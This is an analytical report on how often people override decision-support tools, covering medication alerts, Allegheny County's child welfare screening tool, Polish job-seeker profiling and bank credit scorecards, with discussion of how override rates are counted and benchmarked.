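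The overall override rate of 52.6% combines alert types with very different rates. Duplicate-drug alerts made up a third of the total, and prescribers overrode only 28.6% of them. If the practices had switched those alerts off, the overall rate would have risen to about 64%, even if prescribers had responded to every other alert in the same way.

The reviewers did not judge the alerts that prescribers followed, so even the verdict on allergy alerts is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an override is appropriate only when the alert was wrong. Then, of 100 allergy alerts, prescribers overrode six that were right and followed 23 that may have been right or wrong. The share of valid allergy warnings they overrode could be anywhere from about a fifth, if all 23 were right, to 100%, if all 23 were wrong. For kidney alerts, the same calculation gives a range of 76% to 100%. These limits are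 approximate because an override can be appropriate even when the alert is right, for example if the doctor accepts the risk and monitors the patient.

The 12% figure for kidney alerts is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues found almost the same override rate, 78.2%, but judged 29.4% of the overrides appropriate, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 35%. Nanji was a reviewer in both studies, and both report high agreement between reviewers (κ of 0.89 and 0.93). However, Cho and colleagues sampled only prescribers who had received many alerts, and the two sets of criteria may have treated borderline kidney function differently. Both studies found most kidney overrides inappropriate, but high agreement within each study didn't ensure similar results across the two.

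The gap was even wider in the later inpatient study, where Nanji and colleagues judged 96.5% of allergy overrides appropriate but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related alerts. They judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all alert types. According to the summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, these results come from one institution's older, home-built software and may not apply to more common systems. By contrast, in an intensive care study in the 2020 review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers considered 87.5% of those overrides appropriate.

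Studies have fairly consistently found most allergy overrides appropriate, but the share of kidney overrides judged appropriate ranges from about 2% to 88%, so an assessor can't assume that a hospital's kidney overrides are mostly wrong because Boston's were. The type of prescription also matters. In Cho and colleagues' study, reviewers considered about 35% of overrides appropriate for renewals, compared with about 5% for drugs new to the patient.

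### Judging the alert and the response separately

In 2012, McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt published a framework in *JAMIA*, a medical informatics journal, for identifying when prescribers ignore good alerts or follow bad ones. Reviewers first decide whether the alert should have appeared, then separately whether the prescriber's response was acceptable. They classify each case as a successful alert, a justifiable override, a failure to follow a good alert, or an unintended consequence, in which a bad alert leads to a bad response.

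They tested it on alerts about sudden kidney injury. The software warned prescribers when a hospital patient's creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dL in 24 hours while the patient was receiving a drug that could damage the kidneys or build up in the body. Two kidney specialists each reviewed 200 patients, including 100 whom both reviewed, and a third helped settle disagreements. The 300 patients had 487 alerts in total. Subtracting from the totals in McCoy's dissertation gives the following results.

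| | Acceptable response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 317 | 74 |
| Inappropriate alert | 88 | 8 |

Reviewers considered 80% of the alerts appropriate and 17% of the responses inappropriate. Nearly all the inappropriate responses followed appropriate alerts, and McCoy concludes that in most of them the prescriber failed to change or stop a drug. The most common faults in the 96 inappropriate alerts were a change in kidney function too small to matter (37), a temporary change (31) and a dose the prescriber had already adjusted (29). Some alerts had more than one fault.

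The override rate alone would have made prescribers' decisions look much worse than the specialists found them to be. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA* report on the 2012 paper, prescribers initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts, or 82%. The dissertation counts 328 initial deferrals, or 67%, which may leave out prescribers who marked the dose as correct. Since 96 alerts were inappropriate, at least 304 of the 400 overrides, or 76%, were of appropriate alerts. By the reasoning used earlier for tools with a known error rate, at least 76% of the overrides were therefore mistaken, but the specialists found only 74 inappropriate responses to appropriate alerts.

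The two results are compatible because the specialists judged what prescribers did after the first click. Within 24 hours, prescribers had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs, and the specialists considered a response urgent only if it was needed within 48 hours. For some good alerts, the specialists would also have accepted closer monitoring or a note explaining why the patient needed the drug. A prescriber could therefore provide good care by dismissing the alert and dealing with the problem a few hours later, even though the log recorded an override.

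The specialists' verdicts are also uncertain. Their agreement on responses (κ = 0.37) was lower than on alerts. McCoy attributes many disagreements to the lack of a standard for dosing these drugs during sudden kidney injury, and to the specialists' differing tolerance for risk. Reviewers from another specialty might also have disagreed with the kidney specialists about which warnings were useful.

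In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, Park and colleagues judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen alert types that doctors often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant. Doctors can therefore override alerts frequently where four in five are appropriate, as at Vanderbilt, or where fewer than one in ten is relevant.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

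Most inappropriate overrides may do no harm. Only five of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* examined harm. The review lists adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides as "increased" in all five, but that label doesn't show how many patients were harmed. Three of the five studies took place in intensive care units, and the other two collected their data in 2000 and 2002. Intensive care patients are more vulnerable than most primary care patients, so their risk is a poor guide to the harm from overrides in outpatients.

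We can't tell from the Boston outpatient figures which type of override did more harm. Suppose an inappropriate allergy override harms one patient in ten and an inappropriate kidney override harms one in 100. The six inappropriate allergy overrides per 100 alerts would then cause about 0.6 harms, and the 69 inappropriate kidney overrides about 0.7. Kidney overrides would still be inappropriate far more often, but the two types of alert would need almost equal attention.

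Preventing harm may also take more than finding inappropriate overrides. In McCoy's randomised trial, a pharmacist checked a screen every day to monitor patients with sudden kidney injury and see how prescribers had responded to alerts, then recommended changes. Compared with usual care, this did not significantly speed up drug changes or reduce adverse drug events. A small benefit is still possible, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hospital could have prevented an injury each time it finds an inappropriate override.

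Unlike override or acceptance rates, trials can also show whether alerts influence decisions. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on a randomised trial of alerts about drugs that might worsen sudden kidney injury. Doctors stopped the drugs within 24 hours in about 62% of cases with the alert and about 58% without it. A hospital with only the first figure could report that doctors followed most of the warnings, although in most of those cases they would have stopped the drug anyway.

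The alert in Samal and colleagues' trial led to a larger fall in blood pressure, so AHRQ PSNet's summary of the inpatient study is now too broad in saying that medication alerts have yet to improve clinical outcomes.

### Using the clinical figures as a benchmark

Published research reports override rates much more often than it reports whether the overrides were appropriate. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported override rates but only three reported appropriateness. Only three gave the number of patients, the number of physicians and the setting of the studies they covered, which a hospital would need to find studies of similar hospitals. Ray and colleagues rated the 2020 review's methods as medium quality.

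Ray and colleagues also use the 2014 Boston study to question whether high override rates are a sign of alert fatigue. If prescribers were ignoring alerts because they had seen too many, they would probably override every type at a similar rate. In Boston, they overrode 28.6% of duplicate-drug alerts but 85% of suggestions to substitute a drug on the approved list. Ray and colleagues suggest that prescribers may instead have underestimated the importance of some alerts, or that those alerts were poorly designed. If so, making the severity clearer might help more than showing fewer alerts. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a prescriber with alert fatigue may still notice an obvious duplicate while dismissing warnings that take longer to read.

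A hospital can use the published figures to check whether its override rate for one type of alert is unusual, provided it counts overrides in the same way. An 80% override rate for allergy alerts is ordinary. A 40% rate for dose alerts is well below the 82% to 97% in the 2020 review's table, and the hospital should find out why. It may have removed its least useful alerts, or its log may miss prescribers who cancel an order and enter it again. An ordinary rate is not evidence that prescribers are making good decisions, because the hospitals in the published studies often had poor alerts, poor responses or both. To judge those decisions, a hospital has to review its own charts, including a sample of the alerts that prescribers followed.

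Override rates for medication alerts are a poor benchmark for tools that produce a recommendation in every case, such as credit scores. Medication software shows no alert for most orders, and the override rate excludes those orders. In the 2014 Boston study, prescribers overrode 52.6% of alerts, but only about 4% of all orders led to an override. If the software had displayed "go ahead" for every order without an alert, and prescribers had always gone ahead, the same decisions would have produced an override rate of about 4%.

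## Override rates in child welfare screening and other public services

The tool at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline falls between medication alerts and credit scores because it gives almost every report a risk score but sets a default decision for only some of them. Researchers also have records of decisions from before the county introduced the tool, so they can estimate how often staff would have agreed with it anyway.

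### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, or referrals, most of which allege neglect. A call screener speaks to the person making the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

Since August 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services to estimate the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Each child in the household gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

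The first version, used until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the family again, and showed the higher of the two scores. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool flagged the referral for "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could still dismiss it after documenting the reasons. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report that 29.3% of the children in discretionary referrals had such a flag between August 2016 and May 2018. For the others, staff saw a score with no default decision, so strictly speaking they had no recommendation to override.

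### How often supervisors overrode the flags

In an April 2024 research summary, Allegheny County says that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the flags in the early period, citing a 2018 study led by Alexandra Chouldechova. Cheng and colleagues give 21%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reports that staff investigated 77% of referrals that met the flag's criteria, and so dismissed 23%. But according to a footnote in the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed only 61% of the flags, an override rate of 39%.

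| Source | Period | Unit | Flagged but dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | Children | 21% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | Referrals | 23% |
| Allegheny County, 2024 | Early period | Flags | About 25% |
| Allegheny County, 2019 | December 2016 to November 2018 | Referrals | 39% |

The different dates probably don't explain the gap. If supervisors dismissed 21% of flagged referrals until mid-May 2018, and the number of flags per month was steady, they would have had to dismiss almost 90% in the remaining six and a half months to bring the two-year average up to 39%. Counting children instead of referrals doesn't explain it either, because Fogliato and colleagues also counted referrals.

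More likely, the figures cover different cases. Both research teams left out families who already had an open case with the county. They also used scores that the county had recalculated later, so some of their flags were not the ones staff saw at the time. The county doesn't say in its footnote whether it leaves out any referrals. "About a quarter" is a fair summary of the early research, but anyone quoting it should also mention the 39%.

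### Changes since 2018

In November 2018 the county replaced the first model with one that predicted only removal. It also added a low-risk protocol, which at first made dismissal the default for referrals with a score below 10 in which every child was over 11. The county updated the model in January 2019, after a change in the available data. In October 2019 it widened the protocol to cover referrals with scores of up to 12 and no child aged six or under.

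By April 2024, the high-risk default required both a score of at least 18 and a child under 16. When the high-risk or low-risk default applies, screeners no longer see the score. They see only "High Risk Protocol" or "Low Risk Protocol", so they can't treat a score of 18 differently from a score of 20.

These changes would alter the override rate even if supervisors behaved as before. Suppose 300 referrals have a high-risk default and supervisors override 75 of them, or 25%. If the county then adds 200 low-risk defaults and staff override 20, the combined rate falls to 19% (95 of 500). The two kinds of override also take different amounts of effort. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a supervisor must explicitly approve the dismissal of a high-risk referral but not the investigation of a low-risk one.

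Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as in use but gives no override rate. The 2024 summary says only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly". All the figures in the table predate the county's changes to the model and the defaults, so they are a poor guide to how often supervisors override the defaults now.

### Agreement that would have happened anyway

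Staff who follow 77% of a tool's flags may have made most of the same decisions without it. Fogliato and colleagues checked this by calculating which referrals the tool would have flagged between January 2015 and July 2016, when nobody could see a score. Staff had investigated 65% of those referrals.

So for every 100 flagged referrals, staff would have investigated about 65 without the tool, and they investigated 77 with it. If nothing else changed, the tool accounts for a net 12 of the 77 agreements. With a₀ as the agreement rate before the tool and a₁ as the rate afterwards, the net share of disagreements that turned into agreements is

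(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀) = (77% − 65%)/(100% − 65%) = 34%.

This is a net figure. If the tool led staff to investigate 20 referrals they would otherwise have dismissed, and to dismiss 8 they would otherwise have investigated, the difference would still be 12.

Allegheny County also cites an analysis from before the tool, which found that staff dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The 27% is close to the override rate that supervisors later recorded. The analysis and the study by Fogliato and colleagues used different samples, so their figures can't safely be subtracted from each other, but both show that staff were already investigating most of the cases the tool would have flagged.

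The before-and-after comparison assumes that, without the tool, staff would have kept investigating 65% of flagged referrals. That may be wrong, because the share of unflagged referrals they investigated fell from 61% to 49% over the same period. If something unrelated to the tool would have lowered both rates by 12 points, staff would have investigated only 53% of flagged referrals without the tool. The tool would then account for 24 agreements per 100 flagged referrals and would have reversed about half of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

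Unflagged referrals are a poor control group, though, because the county can investigate only a limited number of families. Investigating more flagged referrals may have left less time for unflagged ones.

Fogliato and colleagues checked two other explanations. Investigation rates at each score were similar in 2015 and the first part of 2016, with no sign of an existing trend. The same shift appeared among workers who had handled at least 500 cases in both periods, so staff turnover is unlikely to explain it. Neither check rules out some other change that happened when the tool arrived.

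The tool's default may also have mattered more than its score. Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and found that on average the score was no more strongly linked to decisions after the tool arrived than before, although one additional test suggested that it gained influence among high-scoring referrals. But the odds of investigation for flagged referrals, relative to unflagged ones, rose by a factor of 3.2. Dismissing a flagged referral required a supervisor's approval, so some of this increase may have come from workers avoiding that extra step.

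Before-and-after comparisons become less reliable as the periods move further apart. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 referred after October 2019. The later group had more high-risk children, the county had changed several policies, and the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted schools and social services. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for these differences as far as they could but concluded that they could not fully isolate the tool's effect.

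Abuse reports provided a useful check, because the county must investigate all of them whatever the score. The share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 20% among referrals where staff used the tool and by 18% among abuse reports. Most of the first fall would therefore probably have happened without the tool, but someone looking only at referrals where staff used it could easily have blamed the tool.

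### When staff saw the wrong scores

For about the first year and a half, a fault made the tool show some incorrect scores. In an earlier paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain that database queries sometimes returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". Some case details, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, also changed after the screener ran the tool.

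Fogliato and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Staff investigated a larger share of under-scored referrals than of correctly scored ones with the same recalculated score, although following the displayed scores would have led them to investigate a smaller share. After adjustment, the odds of investigation were 1.7 times as high for under-scored referrals. Among investigated referrals, the odds that the family received services or that the county reopened an old case were 2.8 times as high for the under-scored ones. When the fault hid a flag, staff investigated about as often as when the flag appeared.

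This is good evidence that staff were using other information. They had heard the allegations and could still look up the correct records, and many had learned to do the job before the tool existed. (Whether newer staff would have done as well is a separate question.)

It is weaker evidence that staff recognised the tool's mistakes, because the fault was not random. A query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose correct count is zero, so this part of the fault could affect only families with something in the records. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk than other families with the same recalculated score, and their higher rate of services suggests they were. Staff would probably have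 investigated them more often even without looking at the score.

Most of these decisions were also not strictly overrides, because an under-scored referral usually had no default to override. Wrongly flagged referrals are a much more direct test, because staff had to override the default to avoid a needless investigation, but there were only 41 of them. Staff investigated these referrals more often than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often, a pattern consistent with automation bias.

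But 41 cases are too few to be conclusive. The margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 15 percentage points either way, and the finding on services is based on even fewer cases because it covers only the referrals that staff investigated. Neither result was significant at the 1% level the researchers had chosen. A "wrong" flag also means only that the recalculated score was too low to trigger one, so some of those children may still have needed an investigation.

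### Staff compared with the tool alone

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the tool had made every discretionary decision between August 2016 and May 2018. They assumed the county would investigate all referrals scoring at least 15, where the display changed from medium to high risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

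The totals in the paper also show how often staff disagreed with this imaginary rule.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would investigate, staff did not | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Rule would dismiss, staff investigated | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| All disagreements | 35.4% | 37.1% |

(The paper's text gives 29.5% where the table above has 19.5%, but its own totals are consistent only with the lower figure.)

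Staff discretion reduced the racial gap by more than half because, when staff disagreed with the rule, they mostly chose dismissal for Black children and chose investigation slightly more often than dismissal for white children. The overall disagreement rates don't show this effect because they were almost the same for both groups.

The size of the reduction depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15, partly because it gave about the right total number of investigations. It produced the second-largest gap for the tool alone among the cut-offs they tried from 10 upwards, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off. The county never planned to let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap is for a policy that nobody has used.

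To find out why staff disagreed, the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. In one case, a family scored 20, partly because of its long history with public services, but the child was already in custody and the screener saw no use in an investigation. In another, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's mental health medicine. The tool applied the low-risk default, but the screener intended to override it because the allegation was serious. The tool doesn't consider the caller's allegations, so staff had relevant information that it lacked.

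These interviews are better evidence of how staff worked in 2021 than of why they made the earlier decisions. By 2021 the county was using a later version of the tool, and the researchers showed staff the racial disparity figures before asking how they made fair decisions.

The tool predicted the outcomes it was trained to predict more accurately than staff did. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. These outcomes depend partly on the decision itself, since a court is less likely to remove a child whose family the county never investigated. Staff also told the researchers that they considered immediate safety as well as long-term risk. A supervisor who dismisses the referral about the child in custody may be making a sensible decision that this measure counts as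 an error.

### Whether the tool improved decisions

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions before and after staff got the tool, using nearly 80,000 discretionary referrals from 2010 to 2019. Two of the three authors built the tool for the county, as the paper discloses. Before the tool's introduction in August 2016, staff investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among high-risk referrals, about 65% of the earlier gap in that group. The county's 2024 summary gives 83%, a figure from the paper's 2023 draft, which defined the highest-risk group more narrowly.

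One study credits staff with reducing the tool's disparities and another credits the tool with reducing those of staff, and both can be true. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, the racial gap was 9 points for staff and the tool together, compared with 11 points for staff before the tool and 20 points for the tool alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also examined errors. They counted a case as missed when staff dismissed a referral and a child from it entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. The improvement was among high-risk referrals, where a missed case is roughly an override that turned out badly. The match is inexact because the study grouped referrals by scores from a later version of the tool. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18%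 for both groups, but became more common among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect.

However, staff also carried out more investigations of high-risk families in which no child then entered foster care. This may be a benefit if the investigations led to useful help, but it is a drawback of having fewer overrides if they mainly frightened families.

A randomised trial avoids many of the problems of comparing different periods. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran one in Larimer County, Colorado, randomising child protection workers' access to a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced both the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries and the racial disparities in contact with the agency. The results suggested that the score let staff concentrate on other important features of the allegations. Only 4% of the children involved with the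 agency were Black, so the finding on disparities is based on a small group.

The Larimer tool provided information without a default, so staff had nothing to override. If the agency had chosen a cut-off score and counted departures from it as overrides, a high rate might have looked like a failure to use the tool, even though the children were safer when staff could see the score. Another randomised study in Colorado, by Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to the county's 2024 summary, staff relied less on the score when they had better information from elsewhere, and the tool still cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%.

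### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Staff in Poland's employment offices hardly ever overrode the tool that sorted job seekers into three categories, which affected the help they could receive. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that staff had questioned fewer than one in 100 of the tool's decisions. If the tool was wrong in at least 5% of cases, staff caught at most a fifth of its errors.

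The charge that advisers were rubber-stamping depends on evidence about their working conditions, because the low override rate alone does not show it. AlgorithmWatch described advisers who had too little time to consider the results, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the process was objective.

The most convincing evidence is the EDPS's finding that some managers prohibited any changes. Other advisers may plausibly have kept quiet when they disagreed because they lacked time or feared their supervisors, but the evidence doesn't show how often this happened. A belief that the tool was objective comes closest to automation bias but doesn't prove it.

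Some screeners in Allegheny County made similar complaints. In interviews with Anna Kawakami and colleagues, they described feeling pressure to follow the tool or being reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, according to the county's 2024 summary. Yet supervisors there overrode at least a fifth of the flags. Complaints about pressure are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't measure how many decisions the pressure changes. The Polish offices could have measured this by asking advisers to categorize a sample of job seekers before seeing the tool's answer.

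### Using these figures as benchmarks

The rates from other public services in earlier sections vary almost as widely.

| Service | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny child welfare, 2016–2018 | Dismissing a referral flagged for investigation | 21% to 39% |
| Bail in a large US city | Departing from a recommendation to detain or release | 18% |
| Swedish employment service, 2022 | Departing from the recommended type of support | 13.5% |
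| Polish employment offices, 2014–2019 | Changing a job seeker's category | Under 1% |

The 95% acceptance rate for VioGén, the Spanish police tool, is less useful as a benchmark because it comes from officials quoted in the press and may date from 2014.

Much of the variation comes from what each service counts. The Allegheny figure covers only high-risk flags, so its closest equivalent in the bail study is the 54% override rate for recommendations to detain, not the overall 18%.

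Allegheny's override rate could be very different for the same decisions, depending on how overrides are counted. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, supervisors dismissed the cases of 21% of flagged children. Fewer than a third of children had a flag, so those overrides affected only about 6% of all the children whose cases were at the staff's discretion. If every score of 15 or more counts as a recommendation to investigate and every lower score as a recommendation to dismiss, the rate is about 36%. To compare itself with Allegheny, an agency should therefore calculate its override rate for high-risk defaults alone and check whether its staff also need a supervisor's approval to override them.

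## Override rates in credit decisions

A credit score indicates approval or refusal for every applicant, and loan officers can override it in either direction. Bank supervisors have asked about these overrides since at least the 1990s, and they question high override rates more often than low ones.

### How a scorecard and cut-off work

A scorecard is a table of points used to score credit applicants. To build one, a lender takes a sample of past accounts, sorts them into good and bad by how well the borrowers repaid, and looks for characteristics that separate the two groups. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC's) credit card manual for its bank examiners, describes a normal sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The developers have to infer how the rejected applicants would have repaid.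 Each answer on the application or entry in the credit report is then assigned points, and the total is the applicant's score.

Most scores only rank applicants. To choose a cut-off, the lender also needs the *bad rate* at each score, which is the share of borrowers who fall seriously behind, and an idea of what good and bad accounts are worth. If a good account earns G and a bad one loses L, the earlier rule for when to override gives a break-even bad rate of

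p = G/(G + L).

With a profit of $200 on a good account and a loss of $3,800 on a bad one, the break-even bad rate is 5%. To maximize profit, a lender would set its cut-off so that the applicants just above it had a bad rate of 5%. An officer who approves someone below that cut-off is judging that the applicant's true risk is under 5%, even though the score implies a higher one.

The officer may have a good reason to override the score. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of override: informational overrides use facts the scorecard lacks, policy overrides follow a special rule set by management, and intuitional overrides are based on judgement. An officer who makes a policy override may not disagree with the score. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score, its officers will record high-side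 overrides they had no choice about.

### Low-side and high-side rates

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 6,000 above the cut-off and 4,000 below. Officers decline 480 of those above it and approve 240 of those below.

| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 480 (high-side) | 240 (low-side) | 720 |
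| As a share of that group | 8% | 6% | 7.2% |
| As a share of all applications | 4.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

The FDIC's formulas divide each kind of override by the number of applicants on that side of the cut-off, which gives 8% for high-side overrides and 6% for low-side overrides. A lender could report the same low-side overrides as 2.4% of all applications, but a reader might then wrongly conclude that an applicant below the cut-off had a one in 42 chance of approval, when the chance was one in 17. The share of approved loans is more useful to someone worried about the loan book. The lender approved 5,760 applicants, so low-side overrides make up 4.2% of its new loans.

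The combined rate of 7.2% doesn't show the direction of the overrides. A second lender with the same applicants might decline only 120 people above the cut-off (2%) and approve 600 below it (15%). That is also 720 overrides, or 7.2%, but the second lender makes 6,480 loans and the first makes 5,760. If 10% of the loans approved below the cut-off go bad at both lenders, the first will have 24 bad loans from overrides and the second will have 60. The first lender's more likely problem is lost business, because it declined 480 people its scorecard would have accepted, though nobody will know whether they would have repaid.

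Automation also changes override rates. *Retail Lending*, an examiners' handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, describes systems that sort applications into automatic approvals, automatic declines, recommended approvals and recommended declines. Generally, only the recommendations go to staff. Suppose the first lender's software automatically approves 4,500 applicants and declines 3,000. Officers then see 1,500 recommended approvals and 1,000 recommended declines. With the same number of overrides as before, their high-side rate is 32%, their low-side rate is 24%, and the combined rate is 28.8%, four times the rate for all applications.

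Some borderline applications may have no recommendation for staff to override. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views on mortgage lending, the economist Stanley Longhofer calls "override" a misnomer. He argues that a mortgage score sorts applications into yes, no and maybe, and that the maybes need a person's judgement. If a lender counts every approved maybe as a low-side override, its override rate will reflect both how many applications it sent for review and how often staff disagreed with the score.

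### What supervisors have said

In a bulletin to national banks, the OCC (1997) listed inconsistent use of credit scoring, such as "excessive overrides," among the problems its examiners had found. It told banks to review tracking reports, including those on how overridden loans performed.

The FDIC's March 2007 manual compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off at all. A cut-off is supposed to hold losses near a rate that the bank has chosen, but once officers approve applicants below it, the bank can no longer rely on the predicted loss rate. The FDIC accepts that the override rate may rise temporarily for business reasons, such as while staff learn to trust a new system. It also treats an absence of exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to breach.

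The OCC's April 2021 handbook, *Credit Card Lending*, adds that frequent overrides may mean the model leaves out important information. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo, similarly suggested in the San Francisco Fed's collection that a high rate may mean it is time to redevelop the score. So a high rate may be the fault of the scorecard rather than the staff. To find out which, banks can track overrides by reason, sales channel, score band and approving analyst, as the OCC describes. If 150 of the 240 low-side overrides cite steady rent payments, for example, the lender should test whether adding rent to the scorecard would make most of them unnecessary.

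### Which guidance is in force in 2026

Much of the older US guidance is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued new guidance on model risk. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix, so that document's language on "excessive overrides" is no longer a current OCC standard.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not mention overrides. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which is hard to do properly without knowing which loans were overrides. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from managing models badly.

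The OCC's credit card handbook, *Credit Card Lending* (2021), still has more specific advice. Its page was online in August 2026, and the OCC did not withdraw the handbook in April or in its June bulletin, *Credit Risk* (2026). Some of the handbook's references are out of date because they point to the rescinded bulletins. The FDIC's manual was still on its website in August 2025 but may no longer be current.

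Article 172 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation covers banks that use their own rating models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs, and who may approve this. They must also record the overrides and analyse how the affected loans performed, including the results for each person responsible.

Under the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk, each bank should set a maximum acceptable override rate for every rating model. Staff may make a rating more cautious without limit, but the bank has to restrict how far they can make it more favourable. These overrides usually move a borrower between risk grades and may not change whether the borrower gets a loan, so their rate is not comparable with the low-side and high-side rates above.

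### The 10% rule of thumb

Some lenders believe that examiners become suspicious when overrides exceed 10%. In 1999, a reader of the trade newsletter Compliance Action asked whether such a guideline existed and where it was written. Compliance Action replied that this was "more or less right", and that the "word on the street" was that examiners, at least at the OCC, were using it. But it said that the figure did not appear in the examination procedures and could change quickly.

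The newsletter is good evidence that people in the industry believed in a 10% limit by 1999. Because it named no examiner, bank or examination, it is only weak evidence that examiners applied one. The FDIC's chapters on scoring and underwriting set no numerical limit, and the OCC's 2021 handbook says that banks generally set their own limits for low-side and high-side overrides. A compliance officer can therefore describe 10% as industry folklore with a possible basis in past practice, but not as a regulatory limit.

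The rule also has no clear denominator. The newsletter's phrase, more than 10% "either to approve or to deny", could mean each direction separately or both together. The second lender in the example would pass on its combined rate of 7.2% but fail on its low-side rate of 15%. The first lender would pass on all four of the usual figures but fail badly if an examiner counted only the applications that officers saw.

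*Compliance Action* recommended that lenders set an override rate of 5% or less as the threshold for starting an internal audit, which would look for patterns by branch and loan officer. A lender would first have to choose the denominator for that rate, because the first lender's low-side overrides are more than 5% of applicants below the cut-off but less than 5% of all applications.

### How overridden loans perform

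Banks seldom publish their override rates or how overridden loans perform. The OCC's 2021 handbook states that loans approved despite scores below the cut-off often perform worse than loans with scores above it. It also includes an illustrative table of the kind a bank might keep, which is condensed below.

| Score | Approved | Declined | Bad rate of approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or higher | 350 | 20 | 1–2% |
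| 675–699 | 300 | 40 | 3% |
| 650–674 | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
| 600–624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| Below 600 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The OCC labels all of these decisions as overrides, which can't be right, because a bank that approves its highest-scoring applicants is following its scorecard. The figures make sense if they cover all decisions and the cut-off is 650, where the approval rate drops from 89% to 15%. On that reading, the hypothetical bank's high-side override rate is 9.5% (110 of 1,160) and its low-side rate is 12.6% (72 of 572). Its combined rate is 10.5%, which narrowly breaks the 10% rule.

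About 11% of the low-side loans went bad, compared with 3.3% of the loans above the cut-off. The comparison is unfair because many of the borrowers above the cut-off had excellent scores. *Compliance Action* makes the same mistake when it treats a disproportionate number of overrides among a lender's bad loans as concrete evidence that the system works and the loan officer doesn't. If officers had chosen well enough that only 5% of the 72 low-side loans went bad, the same rate as in the lowest score band the bank accepts, overrides would still have made up 6% of all loans and 9% of the bad ones.

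The OCC recommends comparing low-side overrides with the lowest band above the cut-off. In theory, it says, the highest-scoring overrides should do better than the borrowers who barely passed, because officers are supposed to pick the strongest applicants from just below the line, whereas the scorecard accepts nearly everyone just above it. In the table, the overrides did worse, at 8% against 5%. With the profit and loss figures used earlier, the lender would lose an average of $120 on each loan in the 625–649 band.

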